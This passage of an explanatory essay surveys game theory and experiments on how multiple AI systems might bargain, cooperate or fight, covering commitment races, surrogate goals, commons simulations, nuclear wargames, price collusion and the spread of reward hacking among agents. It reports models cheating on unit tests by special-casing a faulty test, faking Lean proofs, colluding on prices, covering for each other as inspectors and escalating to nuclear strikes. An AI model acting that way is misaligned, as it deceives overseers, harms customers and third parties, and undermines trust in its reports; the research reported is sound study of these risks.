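*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop by adding some randomness. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, the program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies what that program does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation usually starts another inside it, but after 99 simulations on average, one of them cooperates without looking. Each simulation above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. The program works much like tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating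 and then copies the opponent's last move. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 1 per cent of the time, so the defector averages 0.03 instead of the 2 it could have had.

With three players, each simulation would start nearly two more, so the number would keep growing. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

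The method also requires that a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation. If it could, it might cooperate there and defect in the real encounter. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the worry that AI systems behave well only when they recognise a test. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection. Two AI powers would therefore gain nothing by showing each other their code unless each could confirm that the other was running the code it had shown.

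### Many equilibria, good and bad

Tennenholtz proved a result known as a folk theorem, by analogy with older results about repeated games. It covers any average payoffs that the players could produce by choosing their strategies independently. A program equilibrium can produce those payoffs if and only if each player gets at least as much as it could still get when the others tried to minimize its payoff.

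In the prisoner's dilemma that minimum is 0, because a player who defects never gets less. Two players could therefore agree on programs that always cooperate with each other, or on a lopsided pair in which A's program always cooperates and B's cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. In the lopsided pair, A averages 0.2 and B averages 2.6. If each program defects against anything except the agreed partner, A can't improve on 0.2 by switching, because a different program would get 0 at best. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

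Being able to read each other's code therefore makes a very good outcome possible but does not guarantee it. To see what might happen in practice, Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs and let the more successful ones become more common. Full cooperation, partial cooperation and universal defection were all possible equilibria, but every starting population they tried ended in full cooperation. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of starting populations did. This is encouraging, though the prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only have to find a way to reach it.

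Language models have given more mixed results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read a strategy's code and predict whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. Across 239 strategies, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. That might be accurate enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If your partner tries to do whatever it predicts you will do, cooperating gives you a higher score than defecting as long as its predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the programs they would need to read have improved too.

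Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model write programs to play against each other, and let it revise each program after seeing the opponent's last version. They told some agents to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They calculated from the scores which kind would spread. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which took over. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

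### Who yields?

The prospects are worse when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can yield or hold firm. If both yield, each gets 3. If only one holds firm, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both hold firm, they crash, and each gets −10.

Neither driver wants to be the one who yields, but yielding is better than crashing. If they can't coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each holds firm with probability *p*, chosen so that the other has no reason to prefer either option:

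3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p*.

The solution is *p* = 1/12. Both hold firm in 1/144 of encounters, or about 0.7 per cent, and each driver averages 2.83.

Programs that can read each other's code could do better by both yielding, but they could also do much worse. By the folk theorem, any outcome in which each program's average payoff is at least 1 can be a program equilibrium. In one such outcome, each program holds firm a third of the time and they crash in one encounter out of nine. This can be an equilibrium because each program would respond to any departure from it by always holding firm.

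A driver can also try to win by removing the option to yield. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, the other does best to yield. An AI could similarly rewrite its code so that it always holds firm, then let its rival read it. Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting danger a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Whoever commits first gets 4 and the other gets 1, so each AI has a reason to commit as early as possible. If two AIs commit before seeing each other's commitments, both will hold firm, with the same result as when neither driver yields and they crash.

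To see how much more likely this makes a crash, suppose each AI will finish binding itself at a random moment during one day, unless it first sees that the other has done so. If each needs an hour to verify the other's commitment, the chance that both commit too close together to notice is

1 − (23/24)² ≈ 8 per cent.

That is nearly twelve times the risk without the race. If verification takes twelve hours, the chance is 75 per cent.

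With the one-hour delay, two AIs that race get about 1.5 each on average, while two that hold back and yield get 3 each. But if one races and the other holds back, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each AI does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the decision whether to race is itself a prisoner's dilemma. AIs that could verify each other's restraint might escape this dilemma as two FairBots do, but they would have to do so before either had bound itself.

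Kokotajlo stressed that coming first depends on more than clock time. An AI that works out its rival's commitment before making its own is already in the weaker position, so it may prefer not to look. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally proposed that an AI could resist pressure by refusing to simulate its rival until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. If both AIs refuse to look, being able to read each other's code does not help them avoid a crash.

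Kokotajlo argued that even AIs clever enough to see this coming might not avoid it. They would all gain if they all thought for longer, but each would gain by committing sooner, so they might make their most important commitments while they still knew little. AIs might also be more likely than people to carry out ruinous threats. People rarely do so, but they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but he thought they might be and that the stakes were high.

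### Fair agents that fight

Even AIs that only wanted a fair deal could end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that commit to punishing bullies but take their ideas of fairness from different parts of bargaining theory. Suppose the two, A and B, have 100 units of computing power to share, and A can use at most 50 of them. Under the mathematician John Nash's rule, the fair split is the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. A could hope for 50 and B for 100, so A gets 33 and B gets 67. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai and Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 117, and each sees the other as a bully.

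Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, described the wider problem as a game in which AI developers are the players and the AIs they deploy are their moves. Ideally, the AIs would produce the best outcome by some standard of welfare that the developers share, and no developer would gain by deploying a different design. But several combinations of AIs may meet both conditions. Suppose two developers want their AIs, A and B, to take turns holding firm. It is equally fair for either AI to go first, but if each is built to expect the first turn, they crash at their first encounter, even though both developers wanted the same thing. Clifton called this the equilibrium selection problem. Even AIs that followed the same rule and agreed on the order of turns could make incompatible demands if each expected to win a war, like Fearon's overconfident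 states.

A singleton could choose an equilibrium for everybody, as a government decides which side of the road people drive on. Where the choice hardly matters to anyone, a published standard would work as well without enforcement, because nobody gains by being the only one to drive on the other side. Agreeing on a standard for who yields would be much harder, since every possible standard favours somebody.

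### Threats against something harmless

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive without first settling who should get the better deal. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal whose only purpose is to attract threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by Caspar Oesterheld, and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

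*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains surrogate goals with the example of a business owner, Bob, whose AI negotiates for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could make his AI care as much about stopping Alice from burning 100 dollars of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the AI refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

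The idea could matter a great deal for an aligned AI whose ruthless rivals might otherwise threaten the people it cares about. It works only if Alice believes that Bob's AI treats the two threats alike, and letting her read its code might convince her. Alice also needs a reason to choose the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his AI slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one, though that would change how it bargained with anybody who didn't know about the surrogate goal. The scheme could also backfire with rivals who have scruples, because someone who would never hurt Bob might be willing to burn money.

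Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow such a goal, using 101 scenarios in which someone made either a harmful threat or an equally costly threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Splitting the task into steps worked much better. The model first recognised the substitute threat, then translated it into the harmful one, and then answered the translation without any mention of surrogate goals. Additional training worked about as well, but it changed the model's behaviour by about 9 per cent in situations where money might burn and nobody was making a threat, compared with 1 to 5 per cent for the step-by-step method.

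The models in these tests, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the results came out. Some at first refused to give in to any threat, so the researchers changed the instructions to get more varied behaviour, because refusing every threat would have made the goal trivial to follow. The experiments showed that an AI could respond to both kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but the researchers did not test whether a rival would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

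### Making every outcome better

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that sometimes leaves at least one of them better off and leaves none worse off than they would have been, however they would otherwise have bargained. It is safe in the sense that nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea in 2022.

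Making the crash in chicken less damaging could leave both drivers worse off. Suppose they agree to cushion their cars, so that each loses 3 instead of 10 in a crash. Holding firm is now less risky, so in the mixed equilibrium each driver does it more often, and the average payoff falls.

| | Original game | Softer crash only | Every outcome adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 3 each | 3 each | 3.5 each |
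| One holds firm | 4 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 4 and 2.5 |
| Both hold firm | −10 each | −3 each | −3 each |
| Chance that each holds firm | 1 in 12 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 12 |
| Average payoff | 2.83 | 2.60 | 3.42 |

The last column moves every payoff halfway towards 4. The crash is as mild as in the middle column, but yielding is also more attractive, so the drivers have the same reasons to hold firm as before. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld set out the two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that players never choose an option if another is better for them whatever the others do. The second is that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

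In the original game, the two payoffs never add up to more than 6, but two of the totals in the last column are higher. Sauerberg and Oesterheld showed that the extra value could come from an option that nobody would normally use. For example, a driver would never choose by itself an option that gave the other driver 7 and left it with nothing, but the two could agree in advance to use that option and share the 7 however the new payoffs required.

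Their results imply that without such an option, this game of chicken has no safe Pareto improvement, even if the drivers can pay each other. Both yielding already gives the largest possible total, so the payoff of 3 cannot change. Raising the payoffs below 3 without changing the game's structure would lower the payoff of 4.

They also found a way round this, replacing the real confrontation with a symbolic one. Each AI chooses a token marked "yield" or "hold firm". Whichever tokens they choose, both AIs then yield in reality and get 3 each. They then make payments so that each ends up with what it would have got if the tokens had been moves in the original game. If both tokens are "hold firm", each AI must pay 13 to end up with −10. Those 26 units go to an outsider who bought the right to any surplus beforehand. The outsider gets 1 if only one token is "hold firm", and nothing if both are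 "yield". If the AIs play as before, that right is worth a third of a unit on average. The two AIs split what the outsider paid for it, which brings their average total up to 6, the most the game allows.

Nobody crashes, and a payment replaces a loss that would have destroyed something. For people caught between two AI powers, that could be worth far more than a third of a unit. But the AIs must be able to afford the payment, and an AI that has just lost 13 has a strong reason to refuse to pay. This is the commitment problem again. They would need a court, or code that moves the money automatically and that neither can change. It is also doubtful that they would play the same way with tokens as with real stakes. Oesterheld and colleagues left surrogate goals out of the final step of their method partly because they feared that a model might be less willing to give in if it knew that no real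 harm would follow.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proposed programs that read each other's code and renegotiate. The programs work out what they would do by default and, if each contains a suitable rule for doing so, replace it with something better for both. Two AIs whose demands were about to lead to war could then settle at the last moment without agreeing on whose demand was fair.

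There may be several possible improvements, and the parties can disagree about which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements much more common in randomly generated games but also tended to make this second round of bargaining harder. If the bargaining fails, the parties are left with the original game, unless one of them has used the delay to commit itself to something worse.

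*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that safe Pareto improvements can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power, but warns that AIs or their overseers might rule out these improvements early. For example, an AI might bind itself to reject any change to its original demands because it mistook an offer to renegotiate for an attempt to weaken it. DiGiovanni has begun designing tests of whether current models act or reason in ways that would block these agreements.

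## What today's AI agents do when they interact

Language models can already play many of the games theorists use to study conflict and cooperation, so researchers can watch how groups of them behave. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways such groups can fail. In miscoordination, agents that want the same thing fail to work together, like two drivers who both want to avoid a crash but swerve into each other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as Fearon's rival states do when they fight instead of settling. In collusion, agents cooperate where people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.

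Aligning every AI with its owner would not prevent conflict, because owners' interests can clash. It might even encourage collusion, because owners profit from high prices.

### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model share a natural resource for twelve months. In one version, the resource is a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they all talk. The remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit, but if it falls below 5 tons it never recovers. The agents can catch 10 tons each every month without harming the stock, but if each takes 20 tons, the lake is empty after one month.

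Piatti and colleagues ran three versions of the game five times each with 15 models. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last all twelve months in eight of its 15 runs, and most models never did. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after the third month, the resource lasted in only five of 15 runs. The researchers suspected that poor foresight caused many of the failures. Groups lasted much longer when the prompt reminded each agent what would happen if everyone took too much, and letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

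Newer models do better, at least when the agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports a similar game with four agents, which tested eleven models with five runs of each version. When all four agents had the same power, groups of GPT-5 made the resource last in every run. Borah then let one agent move last, either as a "boss" with the same limit on its catch as the others or as a "king" that could take everything they had left. GPT-5 groups still made the resource last in every run with a boss, but they failed in every run with a king, and their total earnings were 80 per cent lower than among equals. Groups of GPT-4o, an older model, made the resource last in all five runs with a king.

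*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice. An agent's behavior also depends on the other agents in its group. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) grouped a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models could lead weak ones to behave more like them.

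Borah's king could take from the pool but could not stop the others from taking, so it was not a singleton. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents something closer to a government. Five agents sharing a lake could write laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects and vote on it. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Any agent that could not get seven units of fish in a round, from its catch or savings, dropped out for good.

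Rehm ran 40 games in each condition, five with each of eight models. When fish were plentiful, 75 per cent of the groups that could make laws lasted twelve rounds without any agent starving, compared with 52.5 per cent of the groups that could not. This difference could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, only one of the 40 groups with laws succeeded, and no group without laws did.

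A group on the poor lake could have saved itself by expelling members early. Agents often proposed this and then voted it down. Rehm put the same expulsion law to agents in two forms. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Letting one agent make laws without a vote raised the success rate to only 15 per cent, an increase that again could be due to chance.

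Letting the agents reason for longer worked better. Eleven of 40 groups succeeded, all of them by shrinking. Groups that started with a reserve of 100 units succeeded at the same rate, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model lead eight fictional nations in a wargame lasting 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each. Every model escalated at first, even when nothing hostile had happened beforehand, and all tended to build up arms. In some runs, the score the researchers used to measure escalation rose by more than half in a single turn, and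 they found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

Nuclear strikes were rare except with GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4, which had that training, launched none.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful starting situation with one small model, ten times for each setting. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its word choice less random cut the average by 48 per cent and narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature. But both remedies depend on every side choosing to use them, and a government that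 expects to win by escalating has little reason to do so.

Newer models have not been more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling more than 300 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

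All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule meant to simulate accidents escalated it to all-out war. The rule occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one, and only the side that made the move was told it was an accident.

One of Payne's scenarios, a test of whether an alliance would hold, shows how much the outcome could depend on who was playing.

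| Players | Most extreme action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | Nuclear signalling, with no weapons used | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| Claude against Gemini | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 16 turns |

Time pressure mattered too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly by holding back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne cautioned that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the change.

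In the games about a shift in power, the models' reasoning largely matched Fearon's theory, with arguments for acting before the balance changed. This is weak support for the theory because the rising side's instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, and the models' training data probably contained a good deal of Cold War strategy.

### Cooperation at the customer's expense

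Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them 2 dollars, to 100 customers a day. Each customer will pay up to 10 dollars and buys from the cheaper shop. If both charge 10 dollars, they split the customers and earn 400 dollars each. A shop that cuts its price to 9 dollars gets all the customers and earns 700. But if its rival sells at cost the next day, the first shop earns nothing that day, so it makes 700 dollars over the two days instead of the 800 it would have made by staying at 10. One day of punishment, after which both return to 10 dollars, is enough to keep the price up, and customers together pay 800 dollars a day more than they would if the shops competed fully.

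Competing shops can keep prices high without communicating. In simulations published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing programs could learn to do this by trial and error. The programs kept prices above the competitive level, punished a price cut with a temporary price war, and then gradually raised their prices again. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that language models also settled on high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high those prices were.

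The threat that holds prices up works like tit for tat, which helps two players escape the prisoner's dilemma, but here a third party, the buyer, pays for the cooperation. Making AIs better at cooperating therefore helps people only if people share in the gains. Hammond and colleagues also pointed out that collusion could defeat safety schemes that rely on AIs to check one another, since an AI inspector might do better by covering for the AI it inspects.

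### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with designs and predictions fixed in advance. The experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

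Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, but one test required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if, for example, its program detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer.

Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 or 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see their teammates' work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Cheating rose to 30 out of 68 among agents working alone when they were given that sentence, and fell to 4 out of 68 among agents in teams when it was left out.

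In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. The cheating rate was 94 per cent among agents who saw an accepted cheat and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work. A further experiment varied how many accepted cheats agents could see, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
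|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Other Claude models may not do the same. In an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

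An accepted cheat seems to influence other agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval made a difference. But when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains code that passes the test, which no honest program could do.

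The cheating also carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated again. Among agents who had seen nothing the first time, 32 per cent cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the effect almost disappeared, with 39 per cent cheating compared with 32 per cent. Starting new conversations might therefore be an easy way to limit the damage.

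Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the system had accepted that code. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds.

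Those figures may overstate the effect of a neighbour, because the networks worked on two different problems. On one of them, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. Agents with a cheating neighbour were therefore mostly working on the other problem, where cheating was more tempting. In the smaller experiments, Vaid decided which agents saw a cheat, so those results are better evidence that one agent's cheating causes another's.

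Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating most when they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated if the record showed that it had. A second warning reduced cheating further. In teams with one cheater and no accept or reject labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 per cent without them.

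Cheating on a programming test is very different from joining an attack on humanity, but this kind of spread would weaken the case for having many AIs. In the calculations for a world with ten AIs, each one's alignment was fixed. Suppose instead that nine of the ten start out aligned, that six aligned AIs are enough to keep the world safe, and that each of the nine has a 44 per cent chance of copying the misaligned tenth. The chance that at least six stay aligned is only about 38 per cent. In this example, the world would be safe if all nine behaved as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests.

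The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which a group of agents was trying to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

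The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have learned exploits from one another through a message board. But the agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many of them might have cheated without it, so nobody yet knows how much the board contributed to the cheating.

### People playing the AI powers

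If governments and companies control the most powerful AIs, what happens will also depend on how people behave. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from running 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build AI that would radically transform society. Players take the roles of technology companies and of governments, such as those of the United States and China. The games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and included almost 200 hours of play.

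Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which left the world multipolar. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Players usually formed blocs along national lines, and races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of AI models and algorithms was among the most common events.

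Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. These players usually cooperated only when governments stepped in, for example by taking control of companies or forming partnerships with them. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often depended on an agreement that let both democratic and undemocratic states keep their autonomy.

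These are the recollections of three facilitators, not a count of how the games ended. The designers built the game around a race and wanted to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so players unsurprisingly raced and often faced the threat of catastrophe. The reports of what made cooperation work are more useful, because the game did not require players to cooperate. After four years of watching people play, the facilitators still alternated between optimism and pessimism about how things would turn out in reality.

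### From short games to powerful AIs

Small changes to an experiment can affect the results as much as the choice of model. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. In a scenario where neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93 per cent of 30 runs when prompted in English and 17 per cent when prompted in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

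*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to nuclear-policy questions from eight models. On questions about escalation, the share of answers that favoured a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 to 23 per cent across models. The models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of these questions. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would match itself across five runs about that often, so the answers were less erratic than the figure might suggest. Single answers can't show how a conflict would develop, but these suggest that an AI could find it hard to predict a rival's moves even if it knew which model the rival was using.

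In Borah's experiment, groups of four GPT-5 agents sharing a resource survived in all five runs without a king and failed in all five runs with one. Someone who did not know whether a group had a king, and thought both equally likely, would put its chance of survival at one half. Almost all of that uncertainty would come from not knowing the rules, which somebody had chosen and could change, rather than from chance. Five runs of each kind are very few, though, since a group with a 55 per cent chance of survival would survive all five about one time in 20. Borah also set the models to choose their words with as little randomness as possible, which would make the runs more alike than in ordinary use.

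It is much harder to say whether far more capable agents would behave similarly. Nothing real was at stake in the wargames, and a model may act differently when it thinks a decision is real. Touchent presented the nuclear strike as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching one. Most of the games also limited agents to a fixed list of moves, so they could not copy themselves, verify each other's code or build an AI to enforce a treaty. Any of these might determine how a real conflict between AI powers ends.

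Greater ability could remove some failures and make others worse. An agent with more foresight is less likely to empty a lake by mistake, but it may be better at keeping prices high without getting caught and more patient about deceiving others. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time while the stakes were low. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced, so it would have seemed fairly trustworthy in a test that ended earlier.

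## One AI project, several, or a binding treaty

Nobody can tell from tests of today's agents how AIs much more powerful than these would treat one another. One response is to avoid having rival AI powers by putting the most advanced AI in the hands of a single country, company or international partnership. Critics fear a single AI power more than rivalry, and would rather keep several developers or bind them all with a treaty. The choice depends on whether a singleton would be better than a multipolar world, and whether people could create either safely.

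### What a singleton could fix or ruin

In his 2005 essay, Bostrom named four problems that a good singleton could solve and a world of many independent powers might not. It could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and prevent the wasteful race to colonise space that Hanson modelled. It could change what competition rewards, so that evolution didn't produce a population with miserable or empty lives. It could also prevent extreme inequality.

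A singleton can itself concentrate power, but Bostrom's claim about inequality was about the risk that a state, an elite or a single person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might form a singleton too, but one created before anybody had won could share the benefits more fairly. Suppose ten equal powers each have a 10 per cent chance of winning everything. If they agreed in advance to share equally, each would get a tenth for certain, which is the same on average and far safer. The agreement becomes harder to reach once one power believes its own chance has risen to 60 per cent.

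Bostrom weighed all this against the danger that the singleton would turn out bad. He wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." When a state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and inventions from abroad eventually reach those who stay. Other states may intervene, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to limit the damage in these ways.

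The loss of outside correction could matter more than the chance of going wrong. Suppose any government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and outside pressure gives each tyranny a 5 per cent chance each year of ending. In the long run, about one state in six would be a tyranny. If a single government ruled the world and could never recover from tyranny, the chance that it had become a tyranny would be 63 per cent after a century and close to 100 per cent after a thousand years.

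Tyrannies have always ended so far, partly because dictators die and partly because they depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. AI could replace the soldiers and officials, and a ruling AI wouldn't grow old. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and last for ever. The same technology could protect a good singleton from decay, which might cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to almost nothing. A great deal would therefore depend on what the singleton was like when it formed. Bostrom suggested that a good one could keep a variety of societies inside it as a precaution. They would give reformers something to copy, but they couldn't rescue anyone if the central power went bad.

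A singleton could also do great harm while it was forming, especially if one nation tried to impose it by force on others that could fight back. Rivals that saw this coming would have the reason Fearon described to attack early. Bostrom added that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and dangerous too, so this risk doesn't settle which side should back down.

### Comparing the spread of outcomes

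The claim that multipolar futures have higher variance than a singleton is harder to defend when nobody knows the singleton's values. On a scale from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best possible future), a singleton equally likely to end at either extreme has a variance of 2,500. A multipolar world could match this variance but not exceed it, because no outcome on the scale is more than 50 from the midpoint, and 50² is 2,500.

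There are two ways to defend the claim. One is to assume that people already know the singleton's values are good. If a singleton has a 95 per cent chance of ending at 100 and a 5 per cent chance of ending at 0, its variance is only 475, and a multipolar world with even odds of either extreme is much more variable. But anyone that confident in a singleton would prefer it for its average of 95, whatever the variance of the alternative.

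The other way is to extend the scale below extinction, since a future full of suffering digital workers, or one in which AIs carry out their worst threats, might be worse than extinction. If a multipolar world were equally likely to end at −100 or 100, its variance would be 10,000. But a cruel singleton could create just as much suffering, so the longer scale supports the claim only if such outcomes are more likely without a singleton. That may be true of threats, since a singleton would have no rival to threaten, but it is less clear for suffering caused by indifference or malice.

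We can't decide which future to prefer from variance alone. One forecaster has guessed that an attempt at a unipolar outcome would have a 1/4 chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and an attempt at a multipolar outcome a 3/4 chance. If we score catastrophe as 0 and everything else as 100, both attempts have a variance of 1,875, but the unipolar attempt averages 25 and the multipolar attempt 75.

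The forecaster was more pessimistic about the unipolar attempt because racing leaves little time for safety work and a small group with total power might misuse it. These are one person's guesses. The forecaster also counted a superintelligence run jointly by the nuclear powers as multipolar, while Bostrom would probably call it a singleton. The numbers therefore support cooperation over conquest more than they support many powers over one.

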